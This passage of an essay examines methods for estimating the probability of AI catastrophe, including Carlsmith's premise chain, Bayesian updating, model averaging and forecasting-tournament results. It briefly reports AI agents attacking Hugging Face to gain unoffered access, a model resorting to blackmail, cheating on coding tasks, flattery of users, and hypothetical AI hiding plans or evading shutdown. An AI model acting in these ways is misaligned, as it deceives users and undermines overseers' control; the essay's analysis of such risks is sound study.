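The estimate nearly doubles even if no one changes their mind about alignment. The other figures should change too. If capable agents arrive decades early, researchers lose much of the time Carlsmith was counting on when he gave the third premise only 40 percent. But the early failures he hoped for have also begun to appear.

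The fourth premise has not come true. Its wording also covers only deployed systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still being evaluated. The argument would not cover a catastrophe that began the same way.

### Routes that a chain leaves out

Carlsmith knew that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false, so he treated his 5 percent estimate as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) gave these omitted scenarios more weight, with unintentional deployment as his main example.

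*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a second route in its formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that a well-aligned system still ends in disaster because people can't correct it. With made-up values of 80, 50, 30 and 30 percent, the risk is 12 percent from a misaligned system and 8.4 percent from a well-aligned one. An estimate that included only misaligned systems would miss about two-fifths of the total risk.

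People might also lose control by handing over jobs, decisions and government to AI a little at a time. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith's premises don't cover it because it doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show a society moving toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when conflict and organised resistance would probably change its course.

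### How the number of steps affects the answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2 percent, but Trump won. This estimate didn't account for the fact that whatever got Trump through the early stages, such as his skill as a campaigner, would also help him in the later ones. Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

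Soares suspects the same problem in Carlsmith's report. Forecasters who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50 percent. At 50 percent each, six steps give 1 in 64 and three steps give 1 in 8, whatever the subject. The longer list lowered Soares's own estimate too. He got 77 percent from a three-step version, with the steps at 85, 95 and 95 percent, and 69 percent when he quickly filled in all six.

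He suggests turning the argument around and starting from what survival requires. Suppose that to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Multiplying cautious probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, so the same modest-looking method now produces a 77.5 percent chance of disaster. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly complains that the report frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe. He thinks people should instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

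Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions held. For instance, a research community that wasn't especially competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem. He added that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack. His reply is fair, and it gives a usable way to test an argument, by asking of each step whether the conclusion could still come true without it.

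The superforecasters' answers show roughly how large the effect is. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but when asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1 percent. Part of that fivefold gap may arise because the six figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median overall estimate.

### Assumptions that several steps share

Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether to give each of six premises a probability of 30 or 90 percent, and so uses the average, 60 percent. Multiplying the six figures gives 0.6^6, or a 4.7 percent chance that all the premises are true. That is right if the six doubts are unrelated. But one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, might make all six figures high or all six low. The chance that all the premises are true is then the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, or about 27 percent.

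Shared assumptions have the opposite effect when someone lists several routes to disaster. They lower the total probability, which can't exceed the probability of any assumption that every route depends on. Five independent routes with a 30 percent chance each would give a total of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. But if all five require AI systems to have lasting goals of their own, and there is a 40 percent chance that they will, the total can't exceed 40 percent. Adding more routes with the same requirement wouldn't raise that limit.

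### Small changes in each premise

Even a well-constructed chain is sensitive to small differences of opinion. Carlsmith's product changes as follows if someone adjusts the probability of every premise by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Change to every premise | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **20 points lower** | 0.4% |
| **10 points lower** | 1.6% |
| **Original figures** | 5.1% |
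| **10 points higher** | 12.7% |
| **20 points higher** | 26% |

Few people could justify giving any single premise a probability of 40 percent rather than 50 percent, but shifting all the probabilities by ten points either way changes the answer eightfold. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are misleading when the premises are this uncertain. He calculated a geometric mean of about 1.6 percent and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. The example with 30 and 90 percent shows why an average can mislead. If the doubts are unrelated, about two-thirds of the possible combinations give a risk below 2 percent, but a few very dangerous ones raise the average to 4.7 percent. A reader objected in the discussion of the piece that the geometric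 mean is the wrong way to combine possible worlds. The reader is right if the aim is to decide how much to spend on protection, because the few dangerous combinations are the ones people need protection from.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not use any such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

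They find no suitable reference class for the inductive way, which is to count similar past cases. The deductive way is to calculate from a well-supported theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the size of asteroids relates to their energy and frequency. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Those estimates rest on far shakier assumptions than the asteroid calculations do, and they don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

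The remaining way is subjective. A forecaster offers a personal judgment and asks others to trust it because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting an alien landing. A record is also very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything with one who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

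Their objection is especially strong because governments may use the figures to restrict what people can do. Officials would owe those people a better explanation than a forecaster's feeling that the risk was 10 percent. Even sources that take the risk seriously accept part of the objection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another, so one person could arrive at 1 percent and another at 90 percent without either breaking the rules.

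In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that critics who refuse to give a number for the risk still rely on one. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Both statements require some idea of how large the risk is. Giving that estimate in words instead of a number only makes it harder to examine, because people understand the words so differently.

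Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2 percent. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive has acted as if the chance were lower, even if nobody wrote down an estimate.

But such a choice puts only a limit on the probability, and the official might have rejected the rule for another reason, such as doubting that it would work. Hickman's best example is also an easier case than extinction, because everyone could soon check the forecasts against what happened. In late January 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 45 percent. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasters had raised their estimate to 70 percent by 11 February, and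 Russia invaded on 24 February. Their numbers were useful, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in that way, so its main use is to open the forecaster's assumptions to criticism.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to estimate risk without hiding how little evidence supports the estimate. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six certainly has a star, two certainly don't, and three are unknown. An expert on AI could also give three figures: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it counts against one, and how much remains unknown. A person who reports a 25 percent risk might mean 25, 75 and 0, or 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6. In both cases a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe, but a government should react to them very differently, because the person giving the second set of figures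 is in effect asking for more research.

### Does "AI is different" protect itself from evidence?

Some critics think the argument for AI catastrophe can't be tested, which they consider a deeper problem than unreliable numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the reasoning of the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who considers claims without testable hypotheses to be religious speculation and puts the fear of AI in that category. These critics say that believers in catastrophe can explain away any evidence. Believers can reply that past technologies were not superintelligent, that a superintelligence would find a way round practical obstacles, and that well-behaved models are too weak to be dangerous or have merely learned to seem friendly.

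*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. It compares a friendly AI to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, but the paper argues that nobody should take the second explanation seriously, for the colleague or the AI, without specific evidence of a plot.

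The claim that a new technology is an exception can be correct. In 1944 someone could have doubted the atomic bomb because no explosive had ever been much more than twice as powerful as TNT. The reply that an atomic bomb would be different was true, and physicists had measurements of nuclear reactions to support it. The claim that AI is different should be judged by whether its defenders have comparable evidence for each exception they claim.

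They also have to count evidence in both directions. If dangerous and safe models are equally likely to behave well in a test, they are also equally likely to misbehave, so neither result is informative. Anyone who treats misbehaviour as a sign of danger must therefore treat good behaviour as at least a slight sign of safety. For example, if dangerous models misbehave in 2 percent of tests and safe ones in 1 percent, one bad result doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, and it takes nearly 70 good results to cancel that out.

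Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples of AI misbehaviour from 2025, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They think this is what we would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, bigotry and flattery are all thoroughly human. The incidents do little to show which side is right, because both sides explained them afterwards, and predictions made beforehand are a better test.

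Several expectations from the inside view came true in 2025 and 2026:

- Carlsmith expected companies to build planning agents because they would be useful.
- He also expected that such systems would seek power as a means to other goals. The attack on Hugging Face is a mild example, since the agents gained access that nobody had offered.
- He thought that smaller failures would come before very large ones, and so far they have.

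Others failed or look doubtful:

- Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that a "brain in a box in a basement" could outgrow human society. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), points out that the leading models need so much electricity and computing power that only about five companies can develop them.
- Gyges also argues that human values proved relatively easy to convey to a language model. Defenders answer that the hard part was always to make a system care about those values, which remains unsettled.
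- Soares expected the usefulness of AI to change abruptly as its thinking improved, so that it might pass the dangerous level "in a weekend". Progress on software tasks has been very fast, but it has followed a fairly steady trend.
- He also predicted that a warning would hardly slow the industry, and pointed to the world's failure to ban risky virus research after Covid-19. In September 2026 Amodei, Musk and Altman all supported slower progress. That was more than he predicted, though support is not the same as a binding limit.

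The charge of shielding an argument from evidence is therefore unfair to Carlsmith, who made claims that events could contradict. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, because their central claim is about what happens after AI becomes too powerful to stop, and they expect little of what people observe before then to still apply. They could answer the charge by naming results that would lower their estimate of the risk, such as many years in which increasingly capable agents never tried to escape.

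The correct predictions also differ in how strong they are as evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan expected small failures to come first too, so the success of that prediction doesn't favour either view. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will remain a tool. But the agents were still trying to score well on their task, and the attack doesn't show that they had goals beyond it.

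### Why a persuasive chain can still be wrong

The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes the risk seriously but distrusts anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. One of his reasons is that an argument can seem sound and still fail because its concepts don't quite fit the world. His example is a tax on the value of land, which economists have argued would not distort decisions because nobody can make more land. But officials would have to measure what the land alone was worth, and that measurement could introduce distortions. A government that tried the tax would find out. Someone predicting AI several decades ahead may get no such correction, and the meaning of words like "agent" and "goal" may shift in the meantime.

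He thinks this has already happened to some extent. Many of the early arguments about AI assumed a system that worked out the best action from explicit goals, and people later applied them to language models, which developers build differently. Some arguments also describe an arbitrarily intelligent machine. They may be right about such a machine but still be a poor guide to the next AI system, whose faults could be limited and less dangerous.

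Sempere also worries that a small group of clever people has spent years making the case that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has worked on the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually go and do something else. A newcomer therefore meets polished arguments on one side and improvised objections on the other, like someone debating religion with a professional theologian, who could win every debate and still be wrong. The newcomer should give less weight to having lost the argument, though this imbalance is no reason to think the conclusion false.

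He doesn't think the multiple-stage fallacy is enough to dismiss low estimates. When a careful list of steps produces a low number, he would give some weight to the method being biased and some to the disaster really requiring many things to go wrong. He also distinguishes the probability an argument produces from the probability a person should hold after allowing for flaws in the argument. He estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 10 percent.

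Sempere's doubts apply to sceptical forecasts as well. He gave only about a 40 percent chance that people would be able to build the kind of AI in Carlsmith's first premise by 2070, which now looks far too low. His distrust of long arguments led him to underestimate the first step to come true. He suggested having people on each side make predictions about the near future to see whose way of thinking does better, which would have caught this error.

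## Combining the record with the argument

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to combine a base rate from past technologies with arguments about how advanced AI would work. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = starting odds × likelihood ratio

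The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the estimated risk unchanged, however alarming it looks. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) lists some properties that a measure of how far evidence changes a belief should have, and shows that only the likelihood ratio and rescaled versions of it have them all.

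An estimate of AI risk can start with odds based on the record of past technologies, then multiply them by likelihood ratios that reflect whatever is special about AI. Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting his own figures this way.

### The same evidence from two starting points

His estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction ranged from 0.61 percent to about 6.3 percent, depending on how he counted past inventions. Suppose one person starts from the lower figure and another from the higher, and both then learn that a leading AI model has been hiding its plans from its developers. Both put the chance of such a discovery at 50 percent if a catastrophe is coming and 5 percent if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

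| Step | Lower start | Higher start |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting risk** | 0.61% | 6.3% |
| **Starting odds** | 0.61 ÷ 99.39 = 0.0061 | 6.3 ÷ 93.7 = 0.067 |
| **Odds multiplied by 10** | 0.061 | 0.67 |
| **New risk: odds ÷ (1 + odds)** | About 6% | About 40% |

The first answer stays so low because harmless inventions far outnumber catastrophic ones. Out of 10,000 inventions with the lower risk, 61 would end in catastrophe, and the evidence would appear in about 30 of those. It would also appear in about 497 of the 9,939 harmless cases. So of the roughly 527 inventions with the evidence, only about 30, or about 6 percent, would end in catastrophe.

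These two people agree completely about what the discovery means, but their estimates, which began less than 6 percentage points apart, are now 34 points apart. Multiplying both people's odds by the same ratio leaves the second person's odds 11 times the first's. Much stronger evidence, at 1,000 to 1, would make the gap unimportant by raising the estimates to about 86 and 99 percent. With weaker evidence, people who fully agree about AI can still reach different estimates because they group old inventions differently.

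Real people don't usually agree on the ratio either. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI how certain discoveries would change their forecasts. One possible discovery was that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, implying a ratio of about 10. One of the worried participants would have raised theirs only from 22.9 to 30.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. That person's answers imply a 28 percent chance of the discovery even if no catastrophe followed, so it would have surprised them much less.

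### Counting the same thing twice

Freitas-Groff's average of 6.69 percent for species that displaced others already reflects the effect of a more capable newcomer. Every case in the class involves one, and the class was chosen for that reason. Someone who starts from this rate for AI, then treats the argument that AI could be more capable than humans as ten-to-one evidence, would count that effect twice and arrive at 42 percent.

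The same fact could be new evidence for someone who started from past inventions, since hardly any of them could outthink their owners. But that person can't also count a plausible story of how AI could cause extinction as new evidence, because Freitas-Groff included only inventions that had such a story. Optimists can also count evidence twice. If they group AI with electricity because people can control both, they can't count human control again as evidence of safety.

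An inside-view estimate may already include some of the outside view. Carlsmith says he tried, "hazily," to include outside-view doubts in the probabilities he gave his six premises. A reader who lowers his estimate again because frightening predictions usually fail may be counting the same doubt twice.

Related arguments cause a similar problem. Two arguments that each multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten will together multiply them by 100 if they are independent, which would raise a 0.61 percent risk to 38 percent. If the second only restates the first, the risk rises only to about 6 percent. The second argument should count only as much as it would change the estimate of someone who already knows the first. Three researchers who all became worried by reading the same book don't provide three separate pieces of evidence. The same is true of three reassurances, such as that companies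 will be careful, regulators will step in and the public will object, if all three depend on early failures being visible.

An experiment with AI forecasters gives some idea of how much this matters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that searches the web and estimates the probability of an event. In one version, a language model revised its overall judgment after each search. In others, it rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, did the same for the opposite case, and a program combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. Because search results overlap, Murphy allowed the program to discount them:

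log odds after the evidence = log starting odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

If α is 1, every piece counts in full, and if it is 0, none counts. The best of these versions used an α of 0.35. At that discount, three ten-to-one arguments together are worth about 11 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Even so, that version scored only 65.7 on 80 questions, on a scale where guessing 50 percent every time earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. The starting estimates alone scored 63.1, and the model's overall judgment scored 70.4.

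The 0.35 figure won't apply to arguments about AI risk, because Murphy chose it using the same 80 questions and it also compensates for errors in the model's ratings. But the result is a reason not to expect better forecasts just because someone has written out the multiplication. Murphy also found that asking the model directly for the ratio gave "inflated, frequently wrong-signed weights". People may not make the same mistake, but estimating the two probabilities separately at least forces them to consider how often the evidence would appear in a safe world.

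### Working backwards from an opinion

The calculation depends on enough judgment calls that almost anyone can reach the number they had in mind. A person who believes the risk is 50 percent, but gets 6 percent on the first try, can find another argument, raise a ratio or switch to a reference class with a higher rate. A person who believes it is 1 percent can do the opposite. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for mistakes in an answer that surprises them.

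Writing down the reference class and the likelihood ratios before multiplying makes it harder to choose them to fit a preferred answer. Working backwards openly can also be a useful check. Someone who accepts a starting risk of 0.61 percent and ends at 50 percent has in effect claimed to have evidence that is 163 times as likely if AI turns out to be dangerous as if it turns out to be safe. They should be able to say what that evidence is and why they would be so much less likely to see it if AI were safe.

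### Averaging several models

Another method is to keep several models, weight them and average their answers. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong in 2013, recommends this for problems where no single reference class is clearly right. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food are all outside views, and together they might favour a certain Thai restaurant.

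Muehlhauser's last step is to adjust the combined answer using an inside view. If the diner has just eaten a fruit containing miraculin, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, past reviews are a poor guide to tonight's meal. The diner can safely make this adjustment because they know how miraculin affects taste, but nobody understands advanced AI nearly as well.

Even specialists can find this step difficult. For decades, processors ran faster with each generation, until the trend broke down around 2004. A researcher who later studied the case, and reported on it under Muehlhauser's post, found that engineers had identified the main physical obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But the industry's published figures for future chip speeds stayed far too high until 2007. The industry called those figures targets, not predictions, which may partly excuse the error.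 The researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stall, though some people had warned that it might.

For AI, the choice of weights can matter more than anything else in the average. Here is a made-up case:

| Model | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose technologies** | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06 points |
| **Dangerous inventions** | 30% | 1% | 0.30 points |
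| **Argument that AI will seek power** | 10% | 50% | 5.00 points |
| **Average** | | | **5.4%** |

The forecaster gives 90 percent of the weight to models that make catastrophe very unlikely, but the third model, with the other 10 percent, contributes 93 percent of the total risk estimate. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from the third model to the first would nearly halve the total. The low-risk models can't offset the third model's contribution, however low their estimates, because a probability can't be negative.

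This may seem unfair to the low estimates, but there is a good reason for it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) asks what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound:

risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion would need an argument with almost no chance of being wrong.

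The formula reduces confidence just as much for people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99.9 percent likely, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5 percent. The overall risk is then about 90 percent, and the chance of survival has risen from 0.1 to nearly 10 percent. Allowing for mistakes weakens extreme estimates in either direction but has little effect on moderate ones.

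Averaging is still easy to abuse, since anyone can invent a frightening model and ask for it to be given a small weight. One defence is to limit how much any single line of reasoning can affect the decision. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) contrasts "sequence thinking", which means reasoning step by step through one model and accepting whatever it implies, with "cluster thinking", which means weighing several perspectives and limiting the influence of the less reliable ones. Cluster thinking suits decisions about where to give money. But capping a model's influence because its answer is extreme would also lead people to discount a correct warning, so the cap should depend on how well that kind of reasoning has worked before.

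An ordinary average can also mislead when several models are partly right, because it suits cases where only one is right. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes tests from 2011 in which a method that considered mixtures of models did better than one that tried to identify the single correct model. AI may well need a mixture, since it could spread through hospitals as electricity once spread, while AI agents inside a laboratory behaved more like intruders. A forecaster who had to apply one description to both cases would get one of them wrong.

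### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried participants both accepted the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would end humanity, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants thought it extraordinary to claim that people would live safely alongside machines more intelligent than themselves, which nobody has ever done.

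One participant called these attitudes "default-success" and "default-failure". In Bayes' rule, a default is a choice of starting odds, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move away from them. The table shows how strong that evidence must be for each of three starting points. The third is the unadjusted share of large animal species that died out after humans arrived.

| Final estimate | Starting from 0.61% | Starting from 6.3% | Starting from 50% |
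|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6 to 1 for catastrophe | 6.7 to 1 against | 99 to 1 against |
| **10%** | 18 to 1 for | 1.7 to 1 for | 9 to 1 against |
| **50%** | 163 to 1 for | 15 to 1 for | None needed |
| **90%** | About 1,500 to 1 for | 134 to 1 for | 9 to 1 for |

Two people could therefore both settle on 10 percent although one thinks the evidence about AI is alarming and the other finds it reassuring.

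Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, applies similar reasoning to a related claim, that this could be the most important century in history. He gave a 15 to 30 percent probability that it is. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and each century is equally likely to be the most important, the starting probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Reaching even 15 percent would take evidence that multiplies the odds by between about 180 and 18,000.

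Karnofsky thinks this overstates the burden, because the present century is unusual even apart from the details of AI. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. For the narrower question of when AI will be able to automate scientific research, he cites an estimate from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, based only on how long people had been trying and how much effort they had put in. It gave a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2100. His own figure was about two-thirds, and moving from 20 percent to two-thirds requires evidence of only 8 to 1. The basic point, that a few decades of failure are weak evidence about a project only a few decades old, doesn't depend on the estimate's exact value.

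He also distrusts any rule that would lead people to reject the idea that they were living in the most important century even if they were. A sceptic can answer that the same rule would give the right answer in every other century. That is a fair reason to start with low odds, but not with odds so low that no obtainable evidence could overcome them.

The worried side is right that continued safety alongside superhuman AI would be unprecedented, but so would extinction caused by an invention. The lack of precedent weakens the case for starting at 0.61 percent, but it doesn't show that 50 percent is a better starting point. A forecaster who starts at 50 percent has to defend the comparison with displaced species.

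"Burden of proof" can also mean how likely a danger must be before anyone has to act. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned against launching it in cold weather, but managers wanted stronger proof that it was unsafe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that a possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability when more is at stake. Higher stakes are a reason to act on a small risk, but they don't make the disaster more likely. Someone counts the stakes twice if they raise their starting odds of extinction because it would be terrible, then weigh that again when deciding what to do.

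## How forecasts from each approach have turned out

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on judgment, and one way to check someone's judgment is to compare their earlier forecasts with what happened. Since 2021, several groups have published AI forecasts for specific dates, and some can now be scored because their dates have passed.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, Philip Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would lead the two groups to similar answers.

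Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of participants of the same type, then moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded accurate short-run forecasts, persuasive arguments and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast.

The groups still ended far apart. These are their median forecasts for the period to 2100:

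| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years** | 2.13% | 12% |
| **AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive** | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Any cause kills more than 10% within five years** | 9% | 20% |
| **Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive** | 1% | 6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

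Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, which fits this explanation. The same pattern would also fit a sincere belief that AI will develop fairly normally and become dangerous only once it is very capable.

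The format may also have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account, in which he says he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. Others remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted.

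Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the groups gave similar answers where there was a long record, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about events that had never happened. This is roughly what one would expect from the research on reference classes. After seeing the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent, a bigger change than most participants made.

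Neither group was a representative sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The forecasts may also depend on how the questions were worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 percent with one version of the question, but about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds. Participants in the tournament were more used to probabilities, so the wording probably affected them less, but nobody measured this.

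### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled by events. On AI, both groups had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH, a set of competition problems** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
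| **Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four. Dividing the probability the experts gave each result by the probability the superforecasters gave it produces a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are far from independent. The true ratio may be closer to the 4 to 1 from the Olympiad result alone.

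Superforecasters were less wrong than experts about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts had expected faster technical change than superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Their better results on AI could reflect understanding of the field, or a general tendency to expect rapid progress that happened to be more accurate for AI.

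Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is a success for the simplest form of the outside view. It was partly an easy success, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that predicts no change is wrong about unprecedented disasters only when one occurs.

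The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on every long-run risk it examined. The least and most accurate participants didn't differ reliably in how dangerous they thought AI was. Short-run accuracy therefore gave little reason to prefer low estimates of existential risk over high ones.

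### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The stalemate may have arisen because people hadn't engaged with each other for long enough. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with the 22 people whose views on extraordinary claims came up earlier. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

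The study's forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than most because it excludes outcomes in which people live comfortably but have lost control to AI.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
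|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| **Worried participants** | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to the fall from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

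The researchers then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether AI would be discovered that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical worried participant's from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

That figure is small for such an important discovery because the way probabilities average out makes large average changes in belief rare. The study gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and would lower it to 6.2 percent after some reassuring event. If they give that event a 20 percent chance, their estimate has to rise to 29.7 percent when it doesn't happen, so that the average weighted by probability stays at 25 percent. The most likely result is therefore that they end up slightly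 more worried. A single question rarely changes estimates by more than this on average, because people who expected the answer to settle their disagreement would mostly have settled it already.

Evidence about progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried participants, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability take up much of the public argument, but evidence about them would have done little to change either group's view of the risk.

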